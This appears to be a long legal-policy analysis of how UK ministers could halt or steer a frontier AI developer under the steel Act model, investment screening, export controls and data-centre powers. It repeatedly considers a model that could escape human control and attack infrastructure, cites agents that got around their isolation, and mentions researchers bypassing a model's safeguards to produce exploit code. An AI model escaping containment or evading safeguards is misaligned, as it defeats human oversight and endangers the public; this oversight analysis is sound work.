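The Act applies to any business that makes steel, although ministers had one company in mind. The broad wording is useful because a bill that singles out one company can count as "hybrid", which normally gives that company a right to petition against it and slows the bill down.

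Under section 2 of the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, the business secretary can issue a notice if two conditions are met. It must appear to the minister that certain assets in England have fallen out of use or may do so, and the minister must consider their continued use to be in the public interest. The minister can then direct the company to use the assets, "or not to be used" in a particular way, as the text in UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* puts it. Directions can also require the company to:

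- sign contracts, including contracts of employment
- appoint company officers or manage the business in a particular way
- make payments to people the minister names
- refrain from starting insolvency proceedings
- give the minister information.

According to the explanatory notes to the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, disobeying a direction is a crime, and the minister can ask the High Court for an injunction. If the company still refuses, the minister can take over the assets and enter the premises, by force if necessary.

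Ministers applied the Act to British Steel, and the government helped pay for the raw materials that kept the furnaces running. Jingye kept its shares. The government promised Parliament an update every four weeks. Hansard's *British Steel* (2025) records the update of 20 May, more than five weeks after Parliament passed the Act. Officials were still working on an impact assessment and on regulations for a scheme to compensate steel companies, so Parliament had passed the Act without a full estimate of the costs.

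### A one-day Act for the test case

The steel Act used directions to keep an industrial process going, but the same kind of direction could stop one, as an AI Act would need to do. An Act that let a minister forbid a developer to use named chips or a named model would allow halt orders. Powers like the steel Act's over management and information would work as steering orders.

The main advantage of a new Act over Part 2 is that Parliament can write a trigger to fit the warning, so ministers would not have to show that an emergency is about to occur. An Act passed in one day could apply whenever it appears to the Secretary of State that a model in development may escape human control. The evaluators' report would probably be enough to meet that test. The Act could also grant the full 60 days at once and set heavier penalties than Part 2 allows.

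It would be safer from the courts too, although judges could still review each direction that a minister gave under it.

To pass such an Act in a day, the government would need a majority in the Commons and cooperation in the Lords, which can delay a bill for far longer than 60 days. If Parliament were in recess, both Houses would have to return. During a general election campaign there would be no MPs to recall, so ministers would have only the powers they already had.

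The government would also need a draft bill. Argar described "three and a half weeks' worth of very intense work" on the Coronavirus Bill, even though officials had the influenza draft to start from. A five-page bill takes less time, but AI is harder to define than steel. The drafters would have to decide when one model counts as another's successor, and whether running a model to write code for the next one is part of training.

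Drafting a law in advance could settle many of these questions, and publishing the draft would let outsiders look for mistakes. The House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended consulting Parliament on draft laws for possible emergencies. In the *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19*, ministers promised only to "endeavour" to allow such scrutiny.

A bill also gives the developer warning. Jingye learned of the recall a day before Parliament met, but it could not have moved a blast furnace in that time. An AI developer could copy its model weights to the United States before MPs had finished their first debate. Ministers might therefore use Part 2 to freeze the weights on the first evening, then ask Parliament to pass a law for the longer halt. If they were unsure that even this brief measure met Part 2's conditions, they might not use it, and the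 developer could get a day's notice as Jingye did.

### What a day leaves out

Parliamentary debate improves emergency laws even when it is short. According to a witness's evidence to a committee, published by UK Parliament, the government introduced the Coronavirus Bill without a six-month review and added one after MPs and peers pressed for it. The review was still crude because, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*, MPs could vote only to keep or end the temporary powers as a whole.

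The lockdown regulations, which nobody in Parliament saw beforehand, contained a more basic mistake. They made it a crime to leave home without a reasonable excuse but did not clearly forbid staying out once the excuse had ended. The government corrected this about four weeks later. A similar gap in an AI Act could matter more. If the Act banned "starting" a training run, a developer could argue that it was free to finish one already under way, and 60 days might be long enough to finish it.

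Rushed laws also tend to leave the important decisions to ministers. The Constitution Society calls the directions under the steel Act "disguised legislation", because they can change a company's legal duties without a vote in Parliament. An emergency AI law on the same model would let one minister decide which research stops and for how long. Even if Parliament passed the law in a day, it could limit that power by making the law expire after 60 days unless Parliament voted to renew it. Parliament could avoid the rush by passing a standing power before an emergency, such as the AI shutdown clauses that MPs proposed in 2026.

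## The UK National Security and Investment Act

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets one minister give a company binding orders with no vote in Parliament and no fixed end date. Parliament wrote it to screen takeovers and similar deals, so a minister can use it only when a trigger event (a change of control) has happened or is in prospect. The test case involves no such event, so the Act gives no power over the developer's research, however dangerous it is. But AI companies often make deals, and several common kinds would count as trigger events.

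### Gaining control of a company or an asset

A trigger event happens when one holder's shares or votes in a company rise above 25 percent, above 50 percent, or to 75 percent or more. It also happens when someone gains enough votes to pass or block a class of resolution, or gains a right that lets them materially influence the company's policy. Material influence has no minimum percentage, so a small investor with a board seat might have it. The Act covers a foreign company that carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. The American parent in the test case therefore qualifies, as does its London subsidiary.

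For an asset, the event is acquiring a right to use the asset, use it more than before, or direct how it is used. Assets include land, equipment and commercially valuable "ideas, information or techniques", and the Act's examples include source code, algorithms and software. The Act does not mention model weights, but they are valuable information that developers usually keep secret, so a licence or transfer of them almost certainly qualifies. The weights can be stored abroad as long as someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK, as the London researchers do.

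### Compulsory notification and the definition of AI

In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, a buyer must notify the government before crossing one of the share or voting thresholds. Such a deal is void if completed without approval. Imperial College London's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* explains that a buyer does not have to notify the government when it gains only material influence or purchases an asset. A developer could therefore license its weights to a partner without either of them notifying the government.

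The regulations in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) set out the sectors. They define AI as technology for programming or training software or a device to perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. A company is in the AI sector only if it works on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A frontier developer whose models find and repair security flaws probably qualifies under cyber security.

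The government proposed a new definition in July 2025. It would add the development of AI systems that consumers cannot obtain, or that create or improve AI capabilities, a description that fits an unreleased frontier model well. After consulting, ministers promised to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude routine use of purchased AI, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The change needs secondary legislation, which was still to come in late September, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. The change would affect only who must notify, because ministers can review a deal in any sector.

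### From call-in to final order

A minister begins a review by issuing a *call-in notice*. To do so, the minister must reasonably suspect that a trigger event has happened or is being planned, and that the event has created or may create a risk to national security. For a completed deal, the minister must issue the notice within six months of learning of the deal and within five years of its completion. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer broke the duty to notify. The minister can call in each trigger event only once, unless someone gave the government false or misleading information that materially affected its decision.

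The Act gives these powers to "the Secretary of State", but in practice a Cabinet Office minister exercised them until this year. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that in July the government announced it would move the screening team, the Investment Security Unit, to the renamed business department.

The review can last 30 working days, plus another 45 if the minister needs them, and longer if the buyer agrees. The minister can demand documents and summon witnesses, and time spent waiting for a response does not count toward these limits. The minister can also make an *interim order* that requires or forbids particular acts, but only to stop anyone from undermining the review, for example by copying the weights to another company before the minister has decided.

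The government can keep its actions secret more easily under the Act than under emergency regulations, which ministers must lay before Parliament. An interim order can forbid people from disclosing its contents. The government does not have to publish anything about a deal until it makes a final order, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

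A *final order* has a stricter test. The minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that there is a trigger event and that a risk to national security has arisen or would arise from it. The measures must be necessary and proportionate to that risk, and the minister must first consider any objections. The order can block or undo the deal, require or forbid specific actions, or appoint someone to supervise the company's activities. It lasts until the date it specifies or a minister revokes it.

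Disobeying an interim or final order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government can instead impose a fixed penalty of up to 5 percent of worldwide turnover or £10 million, and add a daily penalty of up to 0.1 percent of turnover or £200,000, whichever is higher in each case. A company with an annual turnover of £10 billion that defied an order for 60 days after receiving a penalty notice could owe £1.1 billion.

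The company can challenge an order by judicial review, normally within 28 days. The court examines whether the decision was lawful and does not decide for itself whether the deal is dangerous.

### How often ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, 16 percent more than the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It called in 60 deals and made nine final orders, down from 17 the year before. One order blocked a deal and the other eight imposed conditions.

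AI accounts for only part of this work. The three sectors with the most notifications were defence, military and dual-use technology, and critical suppliers to government. Critical suppliers, in third place, had 20 percent of notifications, so AI had at most 20 percent. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports call-ins in every listed sector except synthetic biology, so at least one involved AI. It does not list AI among the sectors with final orders.

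Six of the 60 call-ins concerned deals that nobody had notified, so the unit also looks for deals itself. However, White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) notes that the government has never fined anyone for failing to notify.

Final orders came an average of 97 calendar days after the call-in, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), so the 60-day halt in the test case would have ended before a typical final order was made. But the Act sets no minimum period, and a minister could make an interim order on the day of the call-in.

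### What ministers have ordered

The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence of the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. They blocked it because the technology could help build military capabilities. The deal would not have transferred any shares or equipment, so it is a good precedent for a licence of model weights. The only deal they blocked in 2025-26 also involved assets, which Versarien, a British graphene company, planned to put into a joint venture with a Chinese partner.

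Ministers can also undo a completed purchase. In December 2022 they ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders, to sell Upp, a broadband provider in eastern England that it had bought almost two years earlier. LetterOne argued in court that the order was unfair and a disproportionate interference with its property, and that milder measures would have worked. The High Court rejected the challenge in November 2024 and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement of the security risk.

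In November 2024, ministers ordered the Chinese-backed owner of FTDI, a Glasgow chip designer, to sell its 80.2 percent stake. The High Court suspended the sale early the next year while the owner's challenge was pending, because a completed sale would have been hard to reverse. By July 2026, Willow Vision was buying the same stake, and the government had made a final order on that purchase too (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited*, 2026). A forced sale is also a trigger event, so ministers can set conditions on the new purchase.

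Most orders let the deal go ahead. White & Case lists typical conditions, such as security requirements for premises and staff and a duty to tell the government before taking certain actions. Katten (2026) adds limits on transferring intellectual property or data. In 2025, according to RUSI, the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience had to keep manufacturing and supplying from the UK. This was in effect a steering order, although it required work to continue, whereas a halt would stop it.

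None of the published orders appears to concern a frontier AI developer. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips, in 2024, ministers published no order on the deal.

### Deals that could bring the developer within the Act

A minister might argue that training a model is itself a trigger event, because the developer acquires rights in a new asset. A court would probably reject this and require a transaction of some kind, since otherwise every invention in Britain would be open to review.

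For example, if another American company tried to buy the parent, British ministers could call in the deal because the parent has activities in the UK. They could do so even while the two companies were still negotiating.

A funding round is less certain to be a trigger event, because frontier developers often raise their very large sums from many investors, none of whom may cross 25 percent. A new investor might still gain material influence through a board seat or a veto. An investor who already has material influence can buy more shares without causing another trigger event, unless the purchase crosses a threshold or brings the power to pass or block resolutions. The government can no longer call in most earlier rounds, because its six months to do so would usually have started when it read about them in the news.

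Moving weights between group companies can count as well. Bird & Bird (2022) point out that trigger events include transfers within a group. The government plans to exempt internal reorganisations from compulsory notification, but that would not remove the power to call them in. If the London subsidiary assigns each model it creates to the American parent, as a group's research contracts might require, every assignment could be a trigger event. (Export controls on sending weights abroad are a separate matter.)

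A licence to a partner would almost certainly count, as the Manchester case suggests. But the obvious remedy for a dangerous licence is to block it, which would leave the developer free to continue its own research.

Buying or renting computers may fit the test case best, though ministers do not seem to have tried using the Act this way. A developer that buys chips for its British data centre, or leases the building, acquires the right to use equipment or land. If it needs those chips to train the next version of its model, a minister could argue that the danger comes from the acquisition. A final order could then serve as a halt order by forbidding the developer to use the chips for that training.

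The developer would reply that this turns a law about investment into a licensing system for compute. It could also cite the government's published statement on the power, in which ministers say they expect to call in purchases of assets less often than purchases of companies. That statement does not limit the power, but a court might doubt that Parliament meant ministers to screen a company's routine purchases. The government's argument would be stronger for a large new cluster than for replacement parts, and it would fail if the government had known of the purchase for more than six months.

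### A danger with no hostile buyer

The Act does not define national security. In its statement, the government says it considers what the target company does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer would gain, so it gives a lot of weight to the buyer. RUSI finds that ministers have mainly tried to prevent three harms: disruption or dependency affecting critical infrastructure, damage to British defence and intelligence capabilities, and transfers of technology that would help an adversary.

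The government can make a final order even when the buyer is not hostile. Of the nine final orders in 2025-26, five involved buyers linked to the UK and two involved buyers linked to the United States. In October 2026 the government made a final order on an American defence company's purchase of Truflo Marine, a British manufacturer of naval valves, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of a 100% shareholding in Truflo Marine Limited* (2026).

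An AI model that could escape and attack power grids or banks would threaten critical infrastructure no matter who owned it. Courts defer to ministers on what threatens national security, and would probably accept a minister's judgment that such a model does. The case would still be new, because earlier orders dealt with what an owner might do with a company or its technology, while the concern here is that nobody would control the model.

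The harder requirement is that the risk must arise from the trigger event. If a rival bought the developer and changed nothing, the model would be no more dangerous than before, and the developer could argue that the danger came from its research, not the sale. Ministers would need evidence that the deal increased the risk, for instance because the buyer planned to dismiss the safety team or supply far more compute. A funding round might meet the test if the money would pay for the next training run. Moving model weights between equally secure companies in the same group probably would not.

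### Conditions on research

If the deal does add to the danger, the Act is worded broadly enough to allow both kinds of order in the test case. A minister could forbid a training run, require safety tests, or appoint an expert to supervise the research from inside the company. The order could run for years, while emergency regulations expire after 30 days.

A final order can also govern conduct abroad by British nationals and residents, companies formed in the UK and anyone "carrying on business in the United Kingdom". If the American parent sells its older models directly to British customers, it probably meets that description, and a minister could order it to stop a training run in Texas. An American court might refuse to enforce such an order, but if the parent disobeyed, it would risk its British property and sales, as well as penalties based on its worldwide turnover. If only a subsidiary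 does business in the UK, the parent could argue that the order does not bind it.

The conditions must be proportionate, so they may address only the risk that the deal creates. If an investor's money would double the size of a training run, a minister could more easily justify capping the run at its original size than stopping it. Inspections would be easier still to justify.

Suppose the developer in the test case had agreed to a merger a week before the evaluators' warning. The minister could call in the deal at once and make an interim order that kept the weights where they were. An interim order to stop the training would be harder to justify. The minister would have to argue that further training could produce the dangerous model before the review ended, making any later conditions useless. The developer would answer that training began before anyone proposed the merger and that continuing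 it does not interfere with the review. A final order could follow within weeks if officials worked much faster than usual.

The developer could also withdraw from the merger. If no deal were in progress or contemplated, the minister would have no basis for a final order, and the research could continue under the existing owners.

Ministers would therefore have more influence if they acted before an emergency, when a developer wanted a deal badly enough to accept conditions. They could approve a merger or a large investment on condition that the company tell the government before each major training run and let the AI Security Institute test unreleased models. However, they could impose these conditions only when a developer made such a deal, and they would have to show that the deal itself increased the risk.

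## UK export controls on AI technology and model weights

A developer with offices in London and California sends technology between them every day, and export controls let British ministers restrict those transfers without waiting for a merger or large investment, which may be years away. The US government used its own export controls this way in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. British controls cannot forbid work done wholly inside the UK, so their effect on the test case depends on how much of the research needs both offices.

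### What ministers can control

The *Export Control Act 2002* (2002) lets a Secretary of State control exports of goods, transfers of technology and technical assistance given abroad. It defines technology as information that someone can use to develop, produce or use goods or software, or to carry on an activity "of any other kind whatsoever". Model weights clearly fit. A transfer can happen "by any means", including conversation, and ministers can control four kinds:

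- from the UK to another country
- between two places abroad, if a UK person makes or controls the transfer
- within the UK, if there is reason to believe the technology may be used abroad
- from abroad into the UK, if a UK person makes or controls the transfer and there is reason to believe the technology may be used abroad.

A "UK person" is a British national, a company formed in the UK or a Scottish partnership. The developer's London subsidiary is a UK person, but its American parent is not.

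The *Export Control Act 2002* replaced export powers from a 1939 wartime law that, according to the Act's explanatory notes, gave ministers a general power. Unless they are carrying out international obligations or controlling military or cultural items, ministers must now believe, before imposing controls, that the technology's transfer or use could have one of several listed consequences, including harm to the national security of the UK or a friendly state, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and serious crime anywhere in the world.

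Ministers can make a control order without a prior vote, and it stays in force unless either House of Parliament annuls it. By convention they leave 21 days between laying the order before Parliament and bringing it into force, but they can skip the wait if they explain the urgency. Under section 6, an order that expires within 12 months does not have to serve any of the listed purposes. Such an order lapses after 40 days, not counting long adjournments, unless both Houses approve it. A 60-day restriction under section 6 would therefore need one vote in each House, while emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act would need two. Breaching a control order can carry up to ten years in prison, compared with up to three months for breaching emergency regulations.

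### The lists, and what is missing from them

*The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) puts these powers into practice. According to Global Sanctions, an exporter needs a licence if an item is on the control lists, if there are concerns about its end use, or if trade sanctions cover it. The UK's version of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), an older EU law, lists the internationally agreed dual-use items (civilian items that also have military uses), and Schedule 3 of the 2008 Order adds items that the UK controls on its own initiative.

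End-use controls cover items that are not on any control list. A company needs a licence if it knows or suspects that an item may be for weapons of mass destruction, or if the government informs it of that risk. A similar control covers military uses in embargoed countries. Neither control applies to the test case, because the American parent wants the weights for AI research and the United States is not under embargo.

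No entry on the UK's export control lists appears to cover the weights of a general-purpose AI model. The closest entry covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning software that defeats a computer's defences. A model that its developer had adapted to write intrusion software might qualify, but a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking was not specially designed for that purpose.

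Ministers would therefore need to add a new entry, which they could model on recent ones. In March 2024 they laid regulations adding quantum computers, cryogenic equipment and advanced chip technology to Schedule 3, and the controls took effect on 1 April. The entries set measurable thresholds. A quantum computer, for example, is controlled if it has at least 34 working qubits (its basic units of information) and a low enough error rate. The entries also cover related software and technology, so a company cannot avoid the controls by sending the designs instead of the machine.

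An entry for AI could work the same way. The Biden administration's short-lived entry for model weights applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A British entry could follow that model and also cover training code and unpublished research methods. But a compute threshold would also apply to Google DeepMind, whose staff in London and California work on the same models. To avoid disrupting its work, ministers could describe the dangerous model more narrowly or give a general licence to companies other than that model's developer.

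### Emails, servers and remote access

British export controls depend mainly on where technology goes. Under the government's guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, a person's nationality does not matter except for UK persons overseas. A French researcher in London could therefore keep working with listed model weights, while a British colleague visiting California would need a licence to open them there.

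According to the law firm Fieldfisher, a company with shared computer systems needs a licence to send controlled technology to its own overseas offices. It also needs one when an employee abroad opens a file containing such technology, even without intending to pass it on, and when a presentation displays the technology to viewers overseas. It does not need a licence to upload controlled technology to cloud storage, wherever the servers are. A UK developer could therefore store listed weights on an American server without a licence, but would need one before its engineers in the United States could open them.

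The 2008 Order covers phone calls more narrowly than the Act allows. A call counts as an electronic transfer only if the speaker reads out a document containing the technology or describes it closely enough to have the same effect. General advice on fixing a training run would probably not count, although ministers could cover it in a new order.

Someone in California who queries a model on a British server receives an answer but not the model's weights. An entry that listed only weights would probably not cover this kind of remote use. The answer itself might need a licence if it contained other listed technology, such as the code for training the next version.

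### Protection for research and publication

Section 8 of the 2002 Act protects communicating information "in the ordinary course of scientific research", making information public, and passing on information that is already public. Ministers may interfere with these activities only as far as is necessary. The Secretary of State decides what is necessary when making a control order, after considering the reasons for control and the need to respect the freedom to carry on the activity.

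The section is not limited to universities, so the developer could argue that emails between its London and California researchers are ordinary scientific communication. Ministers could answer that sending a complete set of weights is more like delivering a product than discussing a result. That argument is weaker for test results and ideas, which scientists routinely exchange.

The 2008 Order has exemptions for basic research and for technology in the public domain. Basic research must aim mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, not at a specific practical objective. A study of how neural networks store information might qualify, but building a better coding model would not. UK government guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, says the basic research exemption does not apply where there are concerns about the end use, the end user or the destination. The University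 of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* adds that controls on weapons of mass destruction also override the public-domain exemption.

The protection for publication gives the developer an incentive to release the weights to everyone before ministers act. The weights would then be in the public domain, and a control on sending them to California would achieve nothing. A new order would have to forbid publication too, and ministers would have to show that this was necessary, which should not be difficult for a model that might escape human control.

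### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

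The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports former White House AI adviser David Sacks's account that the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic considered the finding minor, and its later tests showed that much weaker models could produce the same exploit code.

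On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for all users. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) called the directive the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

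The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials have often sent such letters to stop chip exports to China, but never one this broad. Under America's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country.

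It is doubtful that this law covers access to a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the weights or source code, and that the department had previously decided that giving someone potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from all countries. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. One company sued on 23 June.

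The government eased and then lifted the controls before the legal argument was settled. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), on 26 June it let listed American organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

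The letter did not forbid research, and American staff could have continued working on both models. But losing foreign users for 18 days put enough pressure on Anthropic that it made commitments about models it had not yet released. The restriction on foreign employees also applied to British researchers in London, so the US government interrupted their work with the models more directly than British export controls could interrupt work in California.

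British ministers could not send a letter like the American one under current rules. They can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an unlisted item, but only on the narrower end-use grounds. To require a licence for a model because it might escape, they would have to publish an order.

### British and EU rules compared

Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation, descends from the same 2009 law as the British rules. National authorities issue most of the licences.

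| Point | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an item | A minister makes an order | The Commission amends the common list, or a member state adopts a national control |
| Grounds | Listed consequences, or none for an order of up to 12 months | International commitments for the common list; public security or human rights for national controls |
| Speed | Immediate if urgent | Parliament and Council normally have two months to object to a change in the common list; national controls can be faster |
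| Unlisted items | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | The same, plus some surveillance technology |
| Electronic transfers | Sending technology abroad or opening it there | Similar, including making it available to people abroad |
| Technical assistance | The Act allows controls connected with any export or transfer control | EU-wide controls cover mainly weapons and some military uses |
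| Research | Exemptions for basic research and public information, plus section 8 | Similar exemptions, but no equivalent of section 8 |

The common EU list is poorly suited to an emergency, because the Commission can add only items that member states have committed to control through international arrangements. Exporters can usually send even a listed item to the United States under a general EU authorisation that covers ten friendly destinations, unless the item is specifically excluded.

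France could act faster under Article 9, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control advanced chip-making machines. A French control could stop the Paris office from sending weights to California or London, but probably not to the training cluster in another EU country, since most dual-use items move freely within the EU.

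### Separating London from California

If ministers listed the unreleased model's weights, its successors' weights, and the code and unpublished methods for training them, and required a licence to export any of these to any country, the order would restrict what London staff sent abroad. They could still use any copy in Britain and train the next version in the British data centre.

This could badly disrupt a training run managed by engineers in California. They could still send instructions to the British machines, because the Act does not cover transfers into the UK by foreigners acting independently of a UK person. But they need to receive error reports, test results and saved copies of the weights. If these were listed technology, the company would need a licence to send them to California. Without one, it would have to stop the run or put London staff in charge. If the London team was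 experienced enough, the interruption might last only a few days.

Advice would be harder to control than files. Ministers could forbid UK persons to provide technical assistance abroad, which would cover a British researcher who flew to California to help with the training. Such a ban would go further than emergency regulations, which probably could not govern that researcher's work in America. But it would not bind an American colleague who made the same trip and joined the parent company's staff. Officials also could not easily tell whether a video call between colleagues contained forbidden advice.

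The American parent could still train from the copies it already had. Losing the London subsidiary's code and results would slow the parent down most if the subsidiary was responsible for an essential part of the project, and might have little effect if the parent only wanted a second opinion.

An export control would be more useful alongside a halt order. It could make copying the newest weights abroad a serious crime as soon as the minister signed it, while officials prepared the halt order under another law. The export control would come too late if the company's systems automatically sent each saved copy of the weights to America.

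### Using the power for this purpose

Ministers would have a good argument that the order served a listed purpose. The Act requires only that the technology's transfer *or use* be capable of harming national security, and it leaves that judgement to the Secretary of State. Ministers would not have to show that moving the weights made them more dangerous, whereas under the National Security and Investment Act the risk must come from the deal. A court would probably defer to a minister who judged that a model able to escape met the test, as it would under that Act.

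If the developer disputed that an accidental escape is a national security matter, ministers could use a 12-month order, which does not need to serve a listed purpose. They would still have to comply with section 8 and use the power as Parliament intended, to control technology leaving British hands. A minister who announced that the aim was to stop the company's research would risk a court striking the order down. Ministers would be safer arguing that the weights should stay where British inspectors can examine them, and producing evidence that this would reduce the danger.

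The developer's best reply would be that its parent already has the weights, so the order protects nobody. That would be persuasive against a ban on sending old weights, but less so against a ban on sending new ones, because each stage of training may bring the model closer to the abilities the evaluators fear. A ban on all scientific communication between the offices would be much harder to defend. Safety researchers in London might need to warn colleagues in California about what they had found, and section 8 would probably require an exception for them.

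Ministers could instead offer the developer a licence on condition that the AI Security Institute tests each new version before its weights leave the country. This would work as a steering order for any version trained in Britain. It would also be easier to justify than a complete ban, since the tests would help show whether the transfer was dangerous.

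## UK powers over data centres and the proposed AI shutdown power

Export controls can keep a model's weights in Britain, but they cannot stop a British data centre from training the next version. Ministers may soon be able to give orders to data centres under the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, whose main purpose is to protect hospitals, water companies and other essential services from cyber attacks. MPs and peers proposed adding an emergency power to shut down AI systems to the Bill. The government rejected the proposal and later added its own clause about AI agents that escape human control.

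### The Bill's progress

The government introduced the Bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords began examining it in detail on 1 September, agreed to the government's AI clause on 26 October, and gave the Bill its third reading, their last stage, on 2 November. Because they had changed the text, the Bill had to return to the Commons. It was still before Parliament in mid-November and does not appear to have received Royal Assent, which would make it an Act, by early December.

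The Bill would come into force in stages. Mayer Brown (2025) expected some provisions to start on the first day or in the second month after Royal Assent. The detailed duties on managing risks and reporting incidents need secondary legislation, which the government promised to consult on first. Until then, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply. They cover cloud computing services but do not treat running a data centre as an essential service.

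### Which data centres it would regulate

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as first introduced, covers data centres based on how much electrical power their computers can draw. The threshold is 1 megawatt for a data centre that serves other organisations and 10 megawatts for one that a company runs only for itself. A site for frontier training would be well above both. Nebius alone plans 65 megawatts of British capacity by 2027.

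Operators would have to manage the risks to their computers and networks and report serious incidents. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) describes a first deadline of 24 hours and a second of 72. The August version of the Bill also required data centre operators to report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. An operator that caught an AI model breaking into its systems might therefore have to tell the regulator within a day, even if customers noticed nothing.

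That would give the government an early warning, but only of trouble with the data centre's own service. A site that trained a dangerous model without any interruption or break-in would comply with these duties.

### Ordering a data centre to switch off a cluster

Part 4 of the Bill goes further. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) explain that clause 43 lets a minister order a regulated firm to take or refrain from an action for reasons of national security. The danger must come from an actual or threatened compromise of the systems behind an essential service, and the minister must consider the order necessary and proportionate. A firm that disobeys risks a penalty of up to £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

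A minister could try to use this power on a training cluster by treating the model as a threat to the data centre that houses it. The government's definition of "compromise" in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes unauthorised access to a system, interference with it or exploitation of it. A model that escaped would probably have to do at least one of these things to the machines it was running on. On this reading, the evaluators in the test case have warned that a data centre's systems may be compromised. A model that could go on to attack banks or power grids would also be a risk to national security.

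The developer would reply that clause 43 protects essential services from attack and does not let ministers supervise what a data centre's customers compute. It could add that nothing has been compromised yet and that the company itself authorised the model to run. The second objection is weaker than the first, because the clause also covers threats and permission to run a model does not extend to letting it break out.

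When the government introduced the Bill, it gave isolating high-risk systems as an example of what the minister could order. Cutting the cluster's outside connections would fit that example closely. It would also achieve much of what the authorities want, because engineers abroad could no longer manage the training run and the London staff could no longer use the model from their office.

Switching the cluster off is harder to justify than disconnecting it. The wording does not appear to rule out a shutdown, but a court would ask why disconnection was not enough. The minister would need evidence that isolation might fail, and could cite the OpenAI agents that got around their isolation in July. Such evidence might support a shutdown while experts checked the barriers. To keep the cluster off for the full 60 days, the minister would need proof that the barriers could not be made safe sooner.

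Ownership of the servers would also affect the wording of an order. If the developer owns its servers and rents only floor space, the servers may not count as the operator's systems. The minister could then direct the operator to cut the servers' power or network connection, which the operator controls.

The government's August amendments would extend clause 43 to firms outside the main rules if they carry on an essential activity or supply something that such an activity depends on. Ministers would name or describe the firms in regulations that both Houses must approve. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. If British hospitals or banks relied on the developer's older models, ministers could perhaps name the developer. But the direction would have to concern the systems behind that supply, or associated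 systems, and the developer could keep its research cluster separate from the computers that serve customers.

### The power to block suppliers

The other new power in Part 4 would let ministers order firms in critical sectors to stop using a risky supplier's products. Martin reports that it adapts the law ministers used to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from British 5G networks. A minister could make the order if they considered that using the product could create a risk to national security and that the order was necessary and proportionate. They would not have to show a compromise or the threat of one.

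Some of its features would suit an AI emergency. Ministers could skip consultation and forbid the recipient to disclose the order, and they would have no duty to send the supplier a copy. An order to do something must allow a reasonable time for compliance, but the tabled text requires no such period for a ban. A data centre could therefore receive a binding ban before the developer knew about it, which would leave less time to copy the weights abroad.

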